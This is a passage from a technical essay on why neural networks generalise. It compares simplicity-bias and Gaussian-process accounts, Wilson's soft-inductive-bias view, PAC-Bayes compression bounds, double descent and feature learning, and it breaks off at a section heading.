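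With seven inputs, "always 0" therefore has a probability of 1/128. If all 2¹²⁸ functions of seven binary inputs were equally likely, its probability would be about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Far more functions have a roughly even mix of 0s and 1s than have nearly all 0s, so spreading the probability evenly over the counts gives each lopsided function a much larger share. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues also proved that in infinitely wide networks this bias grows stronger with each ReLU layer.

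### Why common functions should be simple

Lopsidedness is only one kind of simplicity, so the group turned to algorithmic information theory for a more general reason to expect the common functions to be simple. In this field, an object's Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has a low K because a very short program can print it. For a typical string of a million coin tosses, no such program is much shorter than the string itself.

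Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, considered any computable rule that turns a finite set of inputs into outputs, and asked how often a random input produces a given output x. Their answer is a weaker relative of a theorem by Leonid Levin. The proof turns a high probability into a short description:

- A short program applies the rule to every possible input and counts how often each output appears. This gives the probability P(x) of every output.
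- From these probabilities, the program builds a code that gives common outputs short codewords. A standard construction gives x a codeword of about 1 − log₂ P(x) bits.
- The program and the codeword together specify x. So K(x) is at most −log₂ P(x) plus a constant, which covers the program and the description of the rule.

An output with a probability of 1 in 1,000 gets a codeword of about 11 bits, so if the rule is simple, the output must be simple too. An output with a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸ gets 129 bits, which is enough to write out any string of 128 bits in full, so it may be as complex as a string of coin tosses. Applied to the parameter-function map, the result is

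P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is now a computable estimate of the complexity of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. The ceiling on a function's probability thus falls exponentially as its complexity rises. There is also a geometric way to see this. If a function fills a large region of parameter space, a coarse description of the weights is enough to land in the region, and a coarse description is short.

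The rule has to be much simpler than its typical outputs, or the constant swamps the result. Dingle and colleagues showed that this condition matters by comparing two rules that multiply the input by a 32 × 32 matrix, one with random entries and one with a short description. Both rules sent more than half of the inputs to fewer than 0.1 per cent of the outputs, but only the rule with the short description favoured simple outputs.

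For neural networks, the bound is closer to an analogy than a theorem. The proof enumerates a finite list of inputs, whereas weights are real numbers. Rounding the weights, as any computer does, solves this problem, but others remain. A function of seven binary inputs is a string of only 128 bits, and a program that evaluates a network would take up a good part of that length, so the constant isn't negligible. Nobody can compute K in general either, so in practice one has to use a substitute. The bound implies that any strong bias must be towards simple functions, but as Mingard, Skalse and colleagues point out, it does not explain why networks are biased at all, since it would also hold if every function had the same probability.

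### What random networks compute

Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore measured the bias directly. They used networks with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output, and checked that these could express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions. They sampled up to 10¹⁰ random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared. They estimated a function's complexity by writing its 128 outputs as a string and applying a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which counts the distinct patterns needed to build the string.

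In 10¹⁰ random draws of the weights, the r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(89r), so the most common one appeared in about 1 per cent of the draws and the thousandth in about one of every 89,000. If all functions were equally likely, that many draws would almost certainly never give the same one twice. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. Changing the distribution of the weights made little difference. If the formula holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, but this is an extrapolation, since sampling can measure only the first ten or so.

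The corresponding Gaussian process has much the same prior as the network. Valle Pérez and colleagues took ten handwritten digits from MNIST, for which there are 1,024 possible two-class labellings, and drew 10⁷ labellings from random networks and another 10⁷ from the matching Gaussian process. The frequencies of the labellings were very close in the two samples. This is the most direct support for the third premise of Skalse's argument, because it compares the biases themselves and not just the accuracy that results from them.

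A bias helps only if the functions it favours also suit the data. The marginal likelihood P(S), here the chance that a random network labels the whole training set S correctly, puts a number on this match. A function with true error ε fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, which for an error of 10 per cent and 100 examples is about 1 in 38,000. Bad functions therefore rarely survive the training data, and if P(S) is much larger than this, most of the surviving probability must belong to better functions. A theorem from the PAC-Bayes branch of learning theory makes this precise. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, the average error ε of functions drawn from the posterior satisfies

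−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

If all labellings were equally likely, P(S) would be 2⁻ᵐ and the bound would be just over 50 per cent, no better than guessing between two classes. Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated P(S) from the Gaussian process and compared the bound with the test error of networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. They used 10,000 training images from each dataset and merged the ten classes into two.

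| Dataset | Convolutional: error | Convolutional: bound | Fully connected: error | Fully connected: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 2.3% | 13.4% | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 7.1% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | 34.1% | 51.8% |

For the convolutional network on MNIST, the bound corresponds to a P(S) of roughly 10⁻⁶²⁰, compared with about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ if all labellings were equally likely. The bounds are loose, but they rank the datasets correctly, and they rise with the error when some of the labels are random. So a calculation using only a Gaussian process predicts a good deal about when trained networks will generalise.

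The calculation depends on the variance chosen for the weights. When Valle Pérez and colleagues instead used the variances they measured in trained networks, which were about ten times smaller, every bound exceeded 50 per cent. They suggest that gradient descent may have a better bias than the prior alone. The theorem also concerns functions drawn from the posterior, so it covers trained networks only if training produces functions with about the same probabilities as the posterior does.

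### Changing the prior and keeping the capacity

All of this evidence is correlational. Ordinary networks share a bias towards simple functions, but they also share other properties that might explain why they generalise. Testing this would require changing the bias without changing the network's capacity. This is difficult with ReLU units, because the prior hardly changes with the size of the weights.

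Mingard, Rees and colleagues used networks with tanh units instead. Large initial weights put such a network in the chaotic regime, where similar inputs grow less alike with depth, which weakens its bias towards simple functions. They built networks with seven binary inputs and ten hidden layers of 40 units, which can express every function of those inputs. They varied the scale of the initial weights, σ_w, from 1 to 8 and estimated the prior at each setting from 10⁸ random draws.

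They then chose target functions of varying complexity. For each target, they trained 1,000 networks from random starts on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until each network fit every training label. They tested the networks on the other 64 inputs and compared them with an unbiased learner, which picks uniformly at random from the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training labels.

The unbiased learner did no better than chance on any target. On simple targets, the networks with σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors than those with σ_w = 8. The difference shrank as the targets became more complex, and both did poorly on very complex targets. The networks with σ_w = 1 most often learned a function simpler than the target, while those with σ_w = 8 typically learned a more complex one.

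Even the weaker bias, with σ_w = 8, made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This was not enough, because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. There are about 2ᴷ functions of complexity K, since there are about 2ᴷ programs of that length. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), the total probability at complexity K is proportional to 2^((1−α)K). The table compares the total probability at K = 120 with that at K = 20.

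| α | Total probability at K = 120 relative to K = 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 (all functions equally likely) | About 10³⁰ |
| 0.5 | About 10¹⁵ |
| 0.9 | About 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 |

Complex functions thus dominate unless α is very close to 1. In the networks with σ_w = 1, the total probability was nearly the same at every level of complexity, as it would be with α = 1. With σ_w = 8, it was concentrated on complex functions. The view therefore requires a preference for simplicity strong enough to roughly cancel the growth in the number of functions with complexity.

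In another experiment, Mingard, Rees and colleagues discarded every function above a set complexity limit, this time training on 100 of the 128 inputs. The unbiased learner did best when the limit equalled the target's complexity, and its error grew steadily as the limit rose, much as a classical capacity bound would predict. Raising the limit hardly affected the networks with σ_w = 1, which rarely learned functions much more complex than the target anyway. A strong enough preference for simple functions can therefore have the same effect as a limit on complexity, without excluding any function.

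The change in σ_w affects the prior through the kernel, so it should harm a Gaussian process too. The supplement shows that in the limit of infinite width, infinite depth and very large weights, any two different inputs have zero covariance under the kernel. The prior over labellings is then flat. The Gaussian process can fit any training set, but its predictions on new inputs don't depend on the training data, as we would expect if networks and Gaussian processes generalise for the same reason.

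The experiment does not completely isolate the prior, because σ_w also sets where gradient descent starts. ReLU networks provide a check, because their prior stays almost the same when the initial weights grow. When Mingard, Rees and colleagues trained ReLU networks with the cross-entropy loss, larger initial weights made little difference to generalisation, so large weights are not harmful in themselves. With the squared error, larger initial weights made generalisation worse, which the supplement attributes to solutions that separate the classes by a smaller margin. Networks with nearly the same prior therefore generalised differently, so the prior cannot be the whole explanation even in this small system.

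The evidence from images is less direct. Mingard, Rees and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 images from MNIST and 5,000 from CIFAR-10. Test error again rose with σ_w and with depth, both of which push a network further into the chaotic regime. These systems are too large to calculate fully how the prior and the data interact, so the case that the same mechanism is at work rests on their resemblance to the small networks.

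### Simple functions that networks rarely compute

The inequality P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b) gives only an upper bound. It implies that a function with a large volume is simple, but not that a simple function has a large volume. In Levin's theorem, where random programs run on a universal computer, the shortest program for an output guarantees it a probability of at least 2^(−K), so every simple output is common. A network has no such guarantee, because a pattern that is easy to write as a program may be hard to express in weights.

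Skalse gives the identity function as an example of a simple function that a fully connected network learns badly. A program that copies a string of bits to its output is about as short as a program can be. But the network has no compact way to represent the rule that each output equals the input in the same position, so it must learn the rule separately for every position. If the training examples are all odd numbers in binary, the last bit is always 1, and the network will not reliably copy a last bit of 0.

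The supplement contains a sharper example, with five binary inputs and therefore 32 outputs. One function has the outputs 0011 repeated eight times, and another has 1001 repeated eight times, so both strings are highly regular. With the inputs in numerical order, the first function copies the second-to-last input. The second outputs 1 exactly when the last two inputs agree, which is the XNOR function that a perceptron cannot represent. Networks with σ_w = 1 learned the copying function from 16 examples. The XNOR function never appeared in 10⁸ random draws, and the networks generalised poorly on it. They did worse than chance on the parity function, which depends on whether the number of 1s in the input is odd or even. With seven inputs and 100 of the 128 cases as training data, networks did learn both XNOR and parity, so enough data can make up for a low prior.

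*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) offers a partial answer. Outputs that lie far below the ceiling come from unusually simple inputs, and these are rare, since only about one in 2^δ strings of n bits has a complexity of n − δ. Simple but improbable outputs therefore have little of the total probability between them, so a random network will usually compute a function not far below its ceiling. This is less help with a particular task, because the function we want to learn could still be one of the rare simple functions with a small volume.

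To explain success on real data, the view also needs the premise that the functions worth learning are simple in the way that networks favour. Low Kolmogorov complexity is not the right kind of simplicity, since XNOR and the identity function have it and networks do not favour them. The measured bias still stands, but it cannot be described as a preference for simplicity in general.

### How surprising the shared success is

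Skalse's argument for a common cause depends heavily on its first premise. Suppose that a highly expressive method has a probability r of generalising for reasons of its own. Given that Gaussian processes generalise, networks would almost certainly generalise too if there were a common cause, but would do so only with probability r if the causes were separate. The fact that both generalise therefore favours a common cause by a factor of about 1/r. This is very strong evidence if r is 1 in 1,000, but weak evidence if r is 1/2, because the factor is then only 2.

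The counting argument behind the first premise makes r tiny by assuming that a learning method is equally likely to choose any function that fits the data. But no one builds learning methods that choose this way. Many methods people would think to try, like the nearest-neighbour rule, treat similar inputs alike, and researchers keep the ones that work. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues themselves call the assumption that all functions are equally likely a naive null model.

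Still, r can't be close to 1, because some expressive models generalise badly. The tanh networks with large weights could fit any labels but generalised badly even on simple targets. A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel that falls to zero over a very short distance can also fit any labels, but it predicts roughly zero at any input that isn't very close to a training point. Being expressive and minimally sensitive to distance is therefore not enough for a model to generalise, and it is informative that ordinary networks and kernels both avoid this failure.

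The reasoning behind the bound applies to any simple rule with many more inputs than outputs, and Valle Pérez and colleagues expect their account to extend to other learning methods with simple parameter-function maps. If they are right, a bias towards simplicity is common among expressive models, so the shared success of networks and Gaussian processes is less of a coincidence and weaker evidence for the view. The case then depends more on direct evidence that the two methods have the same prior and that weakening it makes them fail. That evidence is good for small networks on binary inputs, but for large networks on real data it consists mainly of loose bounds and qualitative trends.

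## The view that any flexible model with a soft preference for simplicity will do

If a bias towards simple functions is common among expressive models, neural networks and Gaussian processes may both generalise without any special link between them. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher at New York University, takes this position in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). He argues that both methods, like many other models, combine a space of functions large enough to fit almost anything with a preference for the simpler functions among those that fit. He calls such a preference a soft inductive bias.

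Wilson applies the recipe to three behaviours that researchers often treat as peculiar to deep networks. They are benign overfitting, in which a model can fit pure noise but still predicts well when the data have structure; success with more parameters than training examples; and double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows. He claims that much simpler models reproduce all three and that decades-old theory already explains them.

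### A polynomial that fits a line, a curve and noise

Wilson's running example is the polynomial f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + … + w_J x^J. With a high order J, it can pass through any J + 1 points with distinct inputs. The classical remedy for overfitting is to lower J. Wilson keeps J large and chooses the coefficients to minimise

error on the training data + Σⱼ γʲ wⱼ², with γ > 1

The penalty on a coefficient therefore grows with the order of its term. With γ = 2, the penalty on the coefficient of x¹⁰ is 1,024 times the penalty on a constant term of the same size. If the error term has enough weight, the polynomial passes through every training point, and the penalty only determines which such polynomial is selected.

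We can work this out for five training inputs, with J = 150 and γ = 2. The table gives the lowest penalty at which the polynomial can match each set of outputs, and what it then predicts at x = 0.75.

| Outputs at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 | Pattern | Lowest penalty | Prediction at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 | The line y = x | 1.99 | 0.752 (line: 0.750) |
| 1, 0.25, 0, 0.25, 1 | The curve y = x² | 3.98 | 0.564 (curve: 0.563) |
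| 1, −1, 1, −1, 1 | Zigzag | 1,576 | −1.92 |

The same model recovers the line and the curve almost perfectly. It can also fit the zigzag, but with nearly 800 times the line's penalty. Wilson says the model's fit would be the straight line itself. This is only approximately true, because the penalty squares the coefficients, so several small ones are penalised slightly less than one large one. How steeply the penalty rises with order also matters. With γ = 1, which penalises all orders equally, the zigzag's penalty is only about 66 times the line's, and the prediction from the line's five points rises to 0.82.

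Wilson fitted the order-150 polynomial with γ = 2 to data from two smooth functions, sin(x)cos(x²) and x + cos(πx), and to pure noise. The polynomial described the smooth functions reasonably well and fitted the noise perfectly. He also compared a 15th-order polynomial whose penalty grew as j² with unpenalised polynomials of orders 2 and 15. The data came from a quadratic, a 15th-order polynomial and a cosine, with 10 to 100 training points and 100 repetitions. The penalised polynomial did as well as or better than both unpenalised ones on every problem, at every number of training points.

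### Fitting wrong labels without a network

For evidence of benign overfitting on real data, Wilson relies on an experiment in which Wilson and Izmailov (*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, 2020) repeated the random-label test with a Gaussian process. They used an RBF kernel on CIFAR-10 and trained ten models, each to distinguish one class from the rest. To save computation, they trained each model on only 15,000 pictures, 10,000 of them from outside its class. They gave each new picture the label of the most confident model.

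The Gaussian process reached 100 per cent training accuracy and 10.4 per cent test accuracy on random labels, and 72.8 and 54.3 per cent on the true labels. Wilson overstates the match by calling it an exact reproduction of the network result, because the networks fitted the true labels perfectly and this Gaussian process did not. But the conclusion does not depend on this experiment. Zhang and colleagues had already fitted the true labels exactly with a Gaussian kernel and reached the same 54 per cent test accuracy.

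In a more demanding test, Belkin and colleagues gave 10 per cent of the MNIST digits a random label, so that kernel machines had to fit a mixture of right and wrong labels. One random label in ten is right by chance, so even a perfect classifier would disagree with 9 per cent of the test labels. The table gives test errors for methods that fitted all 15,000 training labels exactly.

| Method | Original labels | 10 per cent random labels |
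|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (RBF) kernel | 2.07% | 12.16% |
| Laplacian kernel | 2.39% | 11.41% |
| Nearest neighbour | 4.60% | 21.21% |

The Laplacian kernel machine matched every wrong training label, yet its error was only about 2.4 points above the unavoidable 9 per cent, and that excess was close to its error on clean data. The wrong labels evidently affected its predictions only very close to the mislabelled digits. With 80 per cent of the labels random, the kernel machines still performed well above chance. The nearest-neighbour rule is just as flexible, but its error rose far more because it copies a wrong label to every test digit whose nearest neighbour is mislabelled. So interpolation can be nearly harmless outside neural networks, but the harm depends on the model's particular bias.

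### Double descent in linear models

*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), by Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, made double descent widely known. Its clearest example is a model linear in its parameters, which passes each input through N random waves and learns only their weights. When more than one set of weights fits the data, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues choose the set with the smallest sum of squares. With 10,000 MNIST digits, test error first followed the classical U and then peaked at N = 10,000, where the model has just enough features to fit the data exactly. At the peak, the model could not classify new digits at all. With more features, the error fell again, to below the bottom of the U. As N goes to infinity, the model becomes a kernel machine with a Gaussian kernel, which did better than every finite N.

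Wilson uses an even simpler linear model, which lets us see why this happens. Each of its d features is the target value plus independent noise of variance 1, like the readings of d imprecise thermometers in one room. With Gaussian targets of variance 1 and 100 training examples, the expected squared error on new cases is roughly as follows.

| Features | 10 | 50 | 90 | 98 | 150 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
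| Test error | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

With 50 features, the model averages the readings, which cancels much of their noise. Near 100, it has barely enough weights to match the training targets exactly, so it needs large weights of opposite signs, which magnify the noise in new readings. With 1,000 features, many sets of weights fit exactly, and the set with the smallest weights spreads them almost evenly over all the thermometers. The additional parameters therefore make a simpler exact fit available, and the error falls to about one divided by the number of surplus features.

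Belkin, Hsu and colleagues found the same pattern in the size of the weights. When they fitted ten points on a line with random ReLU features, the norm of the weights was about 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000, and the larger model's curve looked smoother. They also reported double descent in a network with one hidden layer, in random forests (averages of many decision trees) and in boosting, which adds trees one after another to correct earlier errors.

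The evidence from trees is weaker than it looks. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, point out that the forest experiment first enlarges a single tree and then, once it can grow no further, averages more trees. Error follows a U or L shape as either tree size or the number of trees increases alone. The second descent begins exactly where the plot switches from one to the other, and they could move or remove the peak by switching earlier or later. They found a similar switch in the linear model with random waves. Beyond N = n, the smallest-weights solution still fits only n dimensions, and the extra features only improve the choice of those dimensions. When they measured complexity by the effective number of parameters used on new inputs, the curves became U-shaped again.

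This supports Wilson's view that parameter count is a poor measure of complexity and that double descent needs no new theory. It gives less support to the claim that forests and networks show the same phenomenon, since the peak in forests depends on how the experimenter adds parameters. Curth and colleagues examined only methods outside deep learning. For networks, Wilson and Izmailov found that the peak depends on using a single solution. When they averaged predictions over several independently trained networks and over variations around each, error on CIFAR-100 fell steadily with width, even with 20 per cent of the labels reshuffled.

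### A bound on the error of one simple function

Wilson's theoretical argument starts from the countable-hypothesis bound, where "hypothesis" means a candidate function. Before seeing the data, we assign each function h a prior probability P(h). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples, every function satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √([ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / 2n)

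The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, by which the true error of a single function chosen in advance exceeds its training error by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). We give each function h its own margin t, set so that exp(−2nt²) equals δP(h). The prior probabilities P(h) sum to at most 1, so the chance that at least one function exceeds its margin is at most δ. The bound therefore holds for whichever function training selects, by whatever method.

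We can turn this into a statement about simplicity by fixing a compression scheme in advance and giving a function that compresses to b bits a prior probability of 2⁻ᵇ. For a function that compresses to 10,000 bits, ln(1/P(h)) is 6,931, and at 95 per cent confidence ln(1/δ) is 3. With 50,000 examples, we divide the sum of these two terms by 100,000 and take the square root, which gives 0.263.

| Compressed size in bits | Most by which true error can exceed training error |
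|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 26.3 points |
| 100,000 | 83 points |
| 1,000,000 | 263 points, which guarantees nothing |

Unlike a bound based on VC dimension, this one does not depend on how many other functions the model could represent. It also differs between true and random labels. Almost every random labelling of 50,000 pictures in ten classes takes at least about 166,000 bits to write down, so describing a function that memorises it takes at least that many bits too. The bound is then above 100 points, which is appropriate because random labels leave nothing to learn.

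It is hard to show that real networks are small enough. The small Inception network of Zhang and colleagues has about 1.65 million weights, which take up 53 million bits at ordinary precision, and it would have to shrink more than 360-fold before the bound guaranteed anything. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) achieved compression on this scale by training networks within a random low-dimensional slice of the space of weights and rounding the result to a few learned values. For CIFAR-10 this guaranteed an error of at most 58.2 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for guessing.

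Wilson instead quotes a bound of 16.6 per cent from the same work. That bound uses a prior trained on part of the data and is calculated on the rest. Lotfi and colleagues found that testing such a prior on the remaining data gave a comparable guarantee, and they conclude that bounds with a data-independent prior are more informative about why networks generalise. So the 58.2 per cent bound is more relevant, and it is loose. According to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), the best bounds for networks remain much weaker than estimates from a held-out test set.

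A small compressed size is sufficient for good generalisation but may not be necessary. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) constructs a case in which the true error is negligible but a PAC-Bayes-type bound stays near its maximum. The bound also doesn't explain why training arrives at a compressible function. Wilson's answer is that larger networks have a greater share of their parameter space in flat regions, where small changes in the weights hardly matter. A coarse description of the weights is therefore enough, as in the Oxford group's account of parameter volume. Wilson calls it an open question why larger models have a stronger compression bias.

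### What marginal likelihood has to do with compression

PAC-Bayes bounds apply the same idea to a probability distribution Q over functions. They replace the term ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over functions drawn from Q. Suppose Q is the Bayesian posterior for labels without noise. Each function that fits the training set S then has posterior probability P(h)/P(S), where P(S) is the marginal likelihood. The ratio Q(h)/P(h) is 1/P(S) for all these functions, so the divergence is ln(1/P(S)). This is why the bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated from Gaussian processes includes the marginal likelihood.

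Bernstein and Yue interpret this quantity as a compressed size. If we draw random networks from a reproducible generator until one fits all the training labels, we need about 1/P(S) draws on average, so the draw's number identifies the network in about log₂(1/P(S)) bits. For the convolutional network on 10,000 two-class MNIST digits, P(S) is roughly 10⁻⁶²⁰, which gives about 2,060 bits, whereas writing out arbitrary labels would take 10,000. A high marginal likelihood thus means that the labels take few bits to describe once the prior is given.

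If this explains benign overfitting, the marginal likelihood should fall as labels become noisier, even while the model still fits them. Wilson and Izmailov found this for a Gaussian process on two classes of CIFAR-10 and a residual network on all ten, though they had to approximate the marginal likelihood in both cases. Bernstein and Yue's bound for infinitely wide networks was loose but informative for MNIST digits, and worse than guessing when the labels were random.

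Shuofeng Zhang and Louis, the latter from the Oxford group, compared generalisation bounds in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025). For a 50-layer residual network, the marginal-likelihood bound ranked MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly and tracked how quickly the error on each fell with more data. A well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure based on the trained weights gave nearly the same values for all three. Zhang and Louis also criticise the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues, because a bound can be tight without explaining why a network generalises. But they calculate the marginal likelihood from a Gaussian process, so it cannot reflect any contribution from feature learning.

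The prior in these bounds must be independent of the training data, but the learner need not have used it. Wilson stresses that a badly chosen prior makes the bound looser but never false, so we may train a network by gradient descent with no prior in mind and afterwards bound its error with a prior based on file size. This makes the theory widely applicable, but a good bound is no evidence that the network's own bias matches the prior or that training is Bayesian, because the bound would hold just as well if the network had reached the same compressible function in a different way.

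### How much the network–Gaussian process correspondence still explains

The Oxford group argues that networks and Gaussian processes generalise alike because they have nearly the same prior over functions. Wilson's account requires only that each has a suitable soft preference for simplicity. That preference could come from a penalty in a polynomial, the kernel in a Gaussian process, and parameter volume or the optimiser in a network. If models with no connection to Gaussian processes also generalise while fitting all their training data, then the correspondence between networks and Gaussian processes is not needed to explain why both generalise, and the fact that both do is weaker evidence for the correspondence.

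How strongly the other examples support this view depends on how independent they are, and several are Gaussian processes in another form. If we draw the polynomial's coefficients independently from Gaussian distributions, with the variance of wⱼ proportional to 2⁻ʲ, its outputs are jointly Gaussian. For large J and inputs between −1 and 1, the kernel is proportional to 1/(1 − xx'/2), and the mean prediction without noise is exactly the penalised fit in the table above. The model with random waves also becomes a Gaussian-kernel machine as it grows. These cases show that the recipe works without depth or gradient descent, but they can't show that it works outside kernel methods.

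Better evidence comes from random forests, boosting and the nearest-neighbour rule, which can all fit the training data exactly and still predict well. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues suggest that averaging many fully grown trees gives a smoother function than any one tree. This would be a soft preference for simplicity with a quite different origin. The criticism by Curth and colleagues concerns the shape of the error curve for forests, not whether forests can fit the data exactly and still predict well. It therefore seems that two flexible methods can both generalise without having closely related priors.

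The two views are compatible, however. A random network's bias towards simple functions could be one of many ways to follow Wilson's recipe, and the Oxford group could be right about that case. But the views lead to different predictions. If a common prior explains why both models generalise, a network and its matching Gaussian process should tend to learn the same functions and make the same mistakes. Two models that share only the recipe might agree no more than a network and a random forest do. The recipe is also less specific about when models will fail, because its notion of "simple" depends on an assumption about which functions occur in real data.

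### What Wilson grants to neural networks

Wilson does not claim that networks are ordinary in every respect, and their performance alone sets them apart. The better of Belkin and colleagues' interpolating kernel machines misclassified 49 per cent of greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures, while the small Inception network misclassified 14 per cent of the colour originals. Flexibility and a soft preference for simplicity, which both methods share, cannot by themselves explain this difference. *Fit without fear* (2021), which argues that understanding kernels is a key to deep learning, also leaves open whether kernels can fully explain how networks generalise.

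Wilson says representation learning, in which a network learns its own measure of similarity, is what mainly distinguishes neural networks from other models. He also points to their relative universality. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, work well on many kinds of data, and a language model trained only to continue text can make competitive forecasts of numerical series without further training. Wilson attributes this breadth to a bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity in both the networks and real-world data.

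His remaining example is mode connectivity. Simple curves through parameter space often join two networks trained from different random starts, and the training error stays close to zero along the curve. Researchers used to assume that such networks ended in separate valleys, with regions of high training error between them. The networks along a curve make different predictions on new inputs, so they represent different functions. Wilson notes that neither representation learning nor mode connectivity is strictly unique to networks, since some kernel methods learn their kernels from data and some ensembles of trees show a similar connectivity.

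## The view that networks succeed by learning features

Wilson and the Oxford group accept that neural networks learn features and that Gaussian processes with a fixed kernel cannot, but they treat feature learning as a refinement of a success both methods share. Other researchers give it a much larger role. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, call the lack of feature learning a fatal weakness of the neural tangent kernel as a model of practical networks. On this view, a general preference for simple functions may explain why both methods beat chance, but a network also learns during training which aspects of the input matter, and on some tasks this learning accounts for nearly all of its success.

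A feature is a property of the input, such as an edge or a wheel in a photograph, that a hidden unit or a combination of units responds to. Helias and colleagues describe feature learning as the process by which units become selective for patterns relevant to the task. Relevance depends on the labels, so a method learns features in this sense only if its internal representation changes in response to the labels.

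A fixed kernel, by contrast, sets how similar any two inputs are before it is given any labels. The labels affect only the weights used to sum those similarities into a prediction. Two photographs of cats, one on a sofa and one on a lawn, should count as similar if the task is to name the animal, and as different if the task is to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones. A fixed kernel gives them the same similarity for both tasks. Practitioners often tune a few of the kernel's settings to the data, which helps, but these settings can express only a few of the possible notions of similarity.

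### Finding four inputs out of thirty

A parity function shows how large this disadvantage can be. Each input consists of 30 numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the correct output is the product of four of them. The learner does not know which four, and there are 27,405 ways to choose them.

The kernel of a fully connected random network depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them, so it treats all 30 positions alike. A function drawn from the corresponding Gaussian process is a sum of parities of every size, with independent random coefficients whose variances depend only on the size of the parity. If the prior variance of the output is 1, these variances add up to 1, so the coefficient of each of the 27,405 four-input parities has variance at most 1/27,405.

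This also limits how quickly the process can learn. With n training examples, the mean prediction is a weighted sum of n functions, one for each example. The 27,405 parities are mutually orthogonal (the product of any two averages zero over all inputs), so weighted sums of n functions can capture, on average, at most n/27,405 of the variance of each parity. Because of the kernel's symmetry, the correct parity does no better than this average. After 1,000 examples, the Gaussian process has captured at most 3.6 per cent of the target's variance, and it needs at least 24,665 examples to capture 90 per cent.

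The data contain enough information to identify the correct parity much earlier. A wrong parity matches each label with probability one half, so if a program tests every candidate on 30 examples, the chance that any wrong one matches all 30 labels is about 1 in 39,000.

A network can narrow the search by changing its hidden layers. If its units develop large weights on the four relevant inputs and small weights on the others, only one four-input parity remains, and the network can learn it from few examples. The gradient contains information about which inputs are relevant. For a ReLU unit whose incoming weights have equal size and random signs, the first step of gradient descent moves the weights on the four relevant inputs nine times as far, on average, as those on the other 26.

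But the signal is weak. Each example pushes a weight by 0 or ±1 in suitable units, and the average push on a relevant weight is only 0.0025, so a single unit would need about 80,000 examples to distinguish that average from noise in one step. Parity of uniformly random inputs is also hard for gradient descent, because knowing only some of the relevant inputs doesn't help predict the output at all. Amit Daniely and Eran Malach proved that networks with one hidden layer can learn sparse parities efficiently when the inputs come from certain distributions that make the relevant ones easier to detect.

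### Why conditioning leaves the hidden layers alone

Conditioning the Gaussian process on data doesn't make the network it comes from learn features. To see why, suppose we draw many random networks and keep those that fit the data. We can draw each network's hidden layers first, then its output weights. Given the hidden layers, the outputs are Gaussian, with a kernel equal to the average of h(x)h(x') over the N units of the last hidden layer. This kernel determines how likely the output weights are to fit the data.

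If N is small, the kernel varies from draw to draw. Hidden layers with a suitable kernel survive more often, so conditioning shifts the distribution towards useful features. As N grows, the law of large numbers makes the kernel nearly identical for almost every draw. Almost all hidden layers then have nearly the same chance of surviving, so conditioning on the data barely changes their distribution.

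*Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2025) gives a formal version of this argument, in which the posterior over kernels is the prior reweighted by how well each kernel fits the data. When the kernel has only one possible value, the reweighting has no effect. If the weights depend on one another in a way that leaves the kernel random even at infinite width, the data can still change the kernel's distribution. Helias and colleagues reach the same conclusion for ordinary networks by comparing two terms in the logarithm of the posterior. One holds the kernel at its prior value and grows with the width, and the other pulls it towards the labels and grows with the number of examples. With a fixed number of examples and unlimited width, the first term dominates, and the network learns only its output weights.

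Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, proved that the posterior over functions converges to that of the Gaussian process, and that the posterior of each weight converges to its prior. The second result includes the output weights, because the network spreads what it learns over so many of them that each changes by a vanishing amount. They warn that one can infer little about any particular finite network from this result about weights.

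Their experiment used a version of guess-and-check. At each of four widths, they drew two million random networks with three hidden layers and accepted each with a probability that depended on how well it fitted a small training set. They accepted 3,187 networks at width 1 and 8,596 at width 1,000. The predictions of the accepted networks approached those of the NNGP as the width grew, and clearly differed from those of the NTK.

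### Targets that networks learn from far fewer examples

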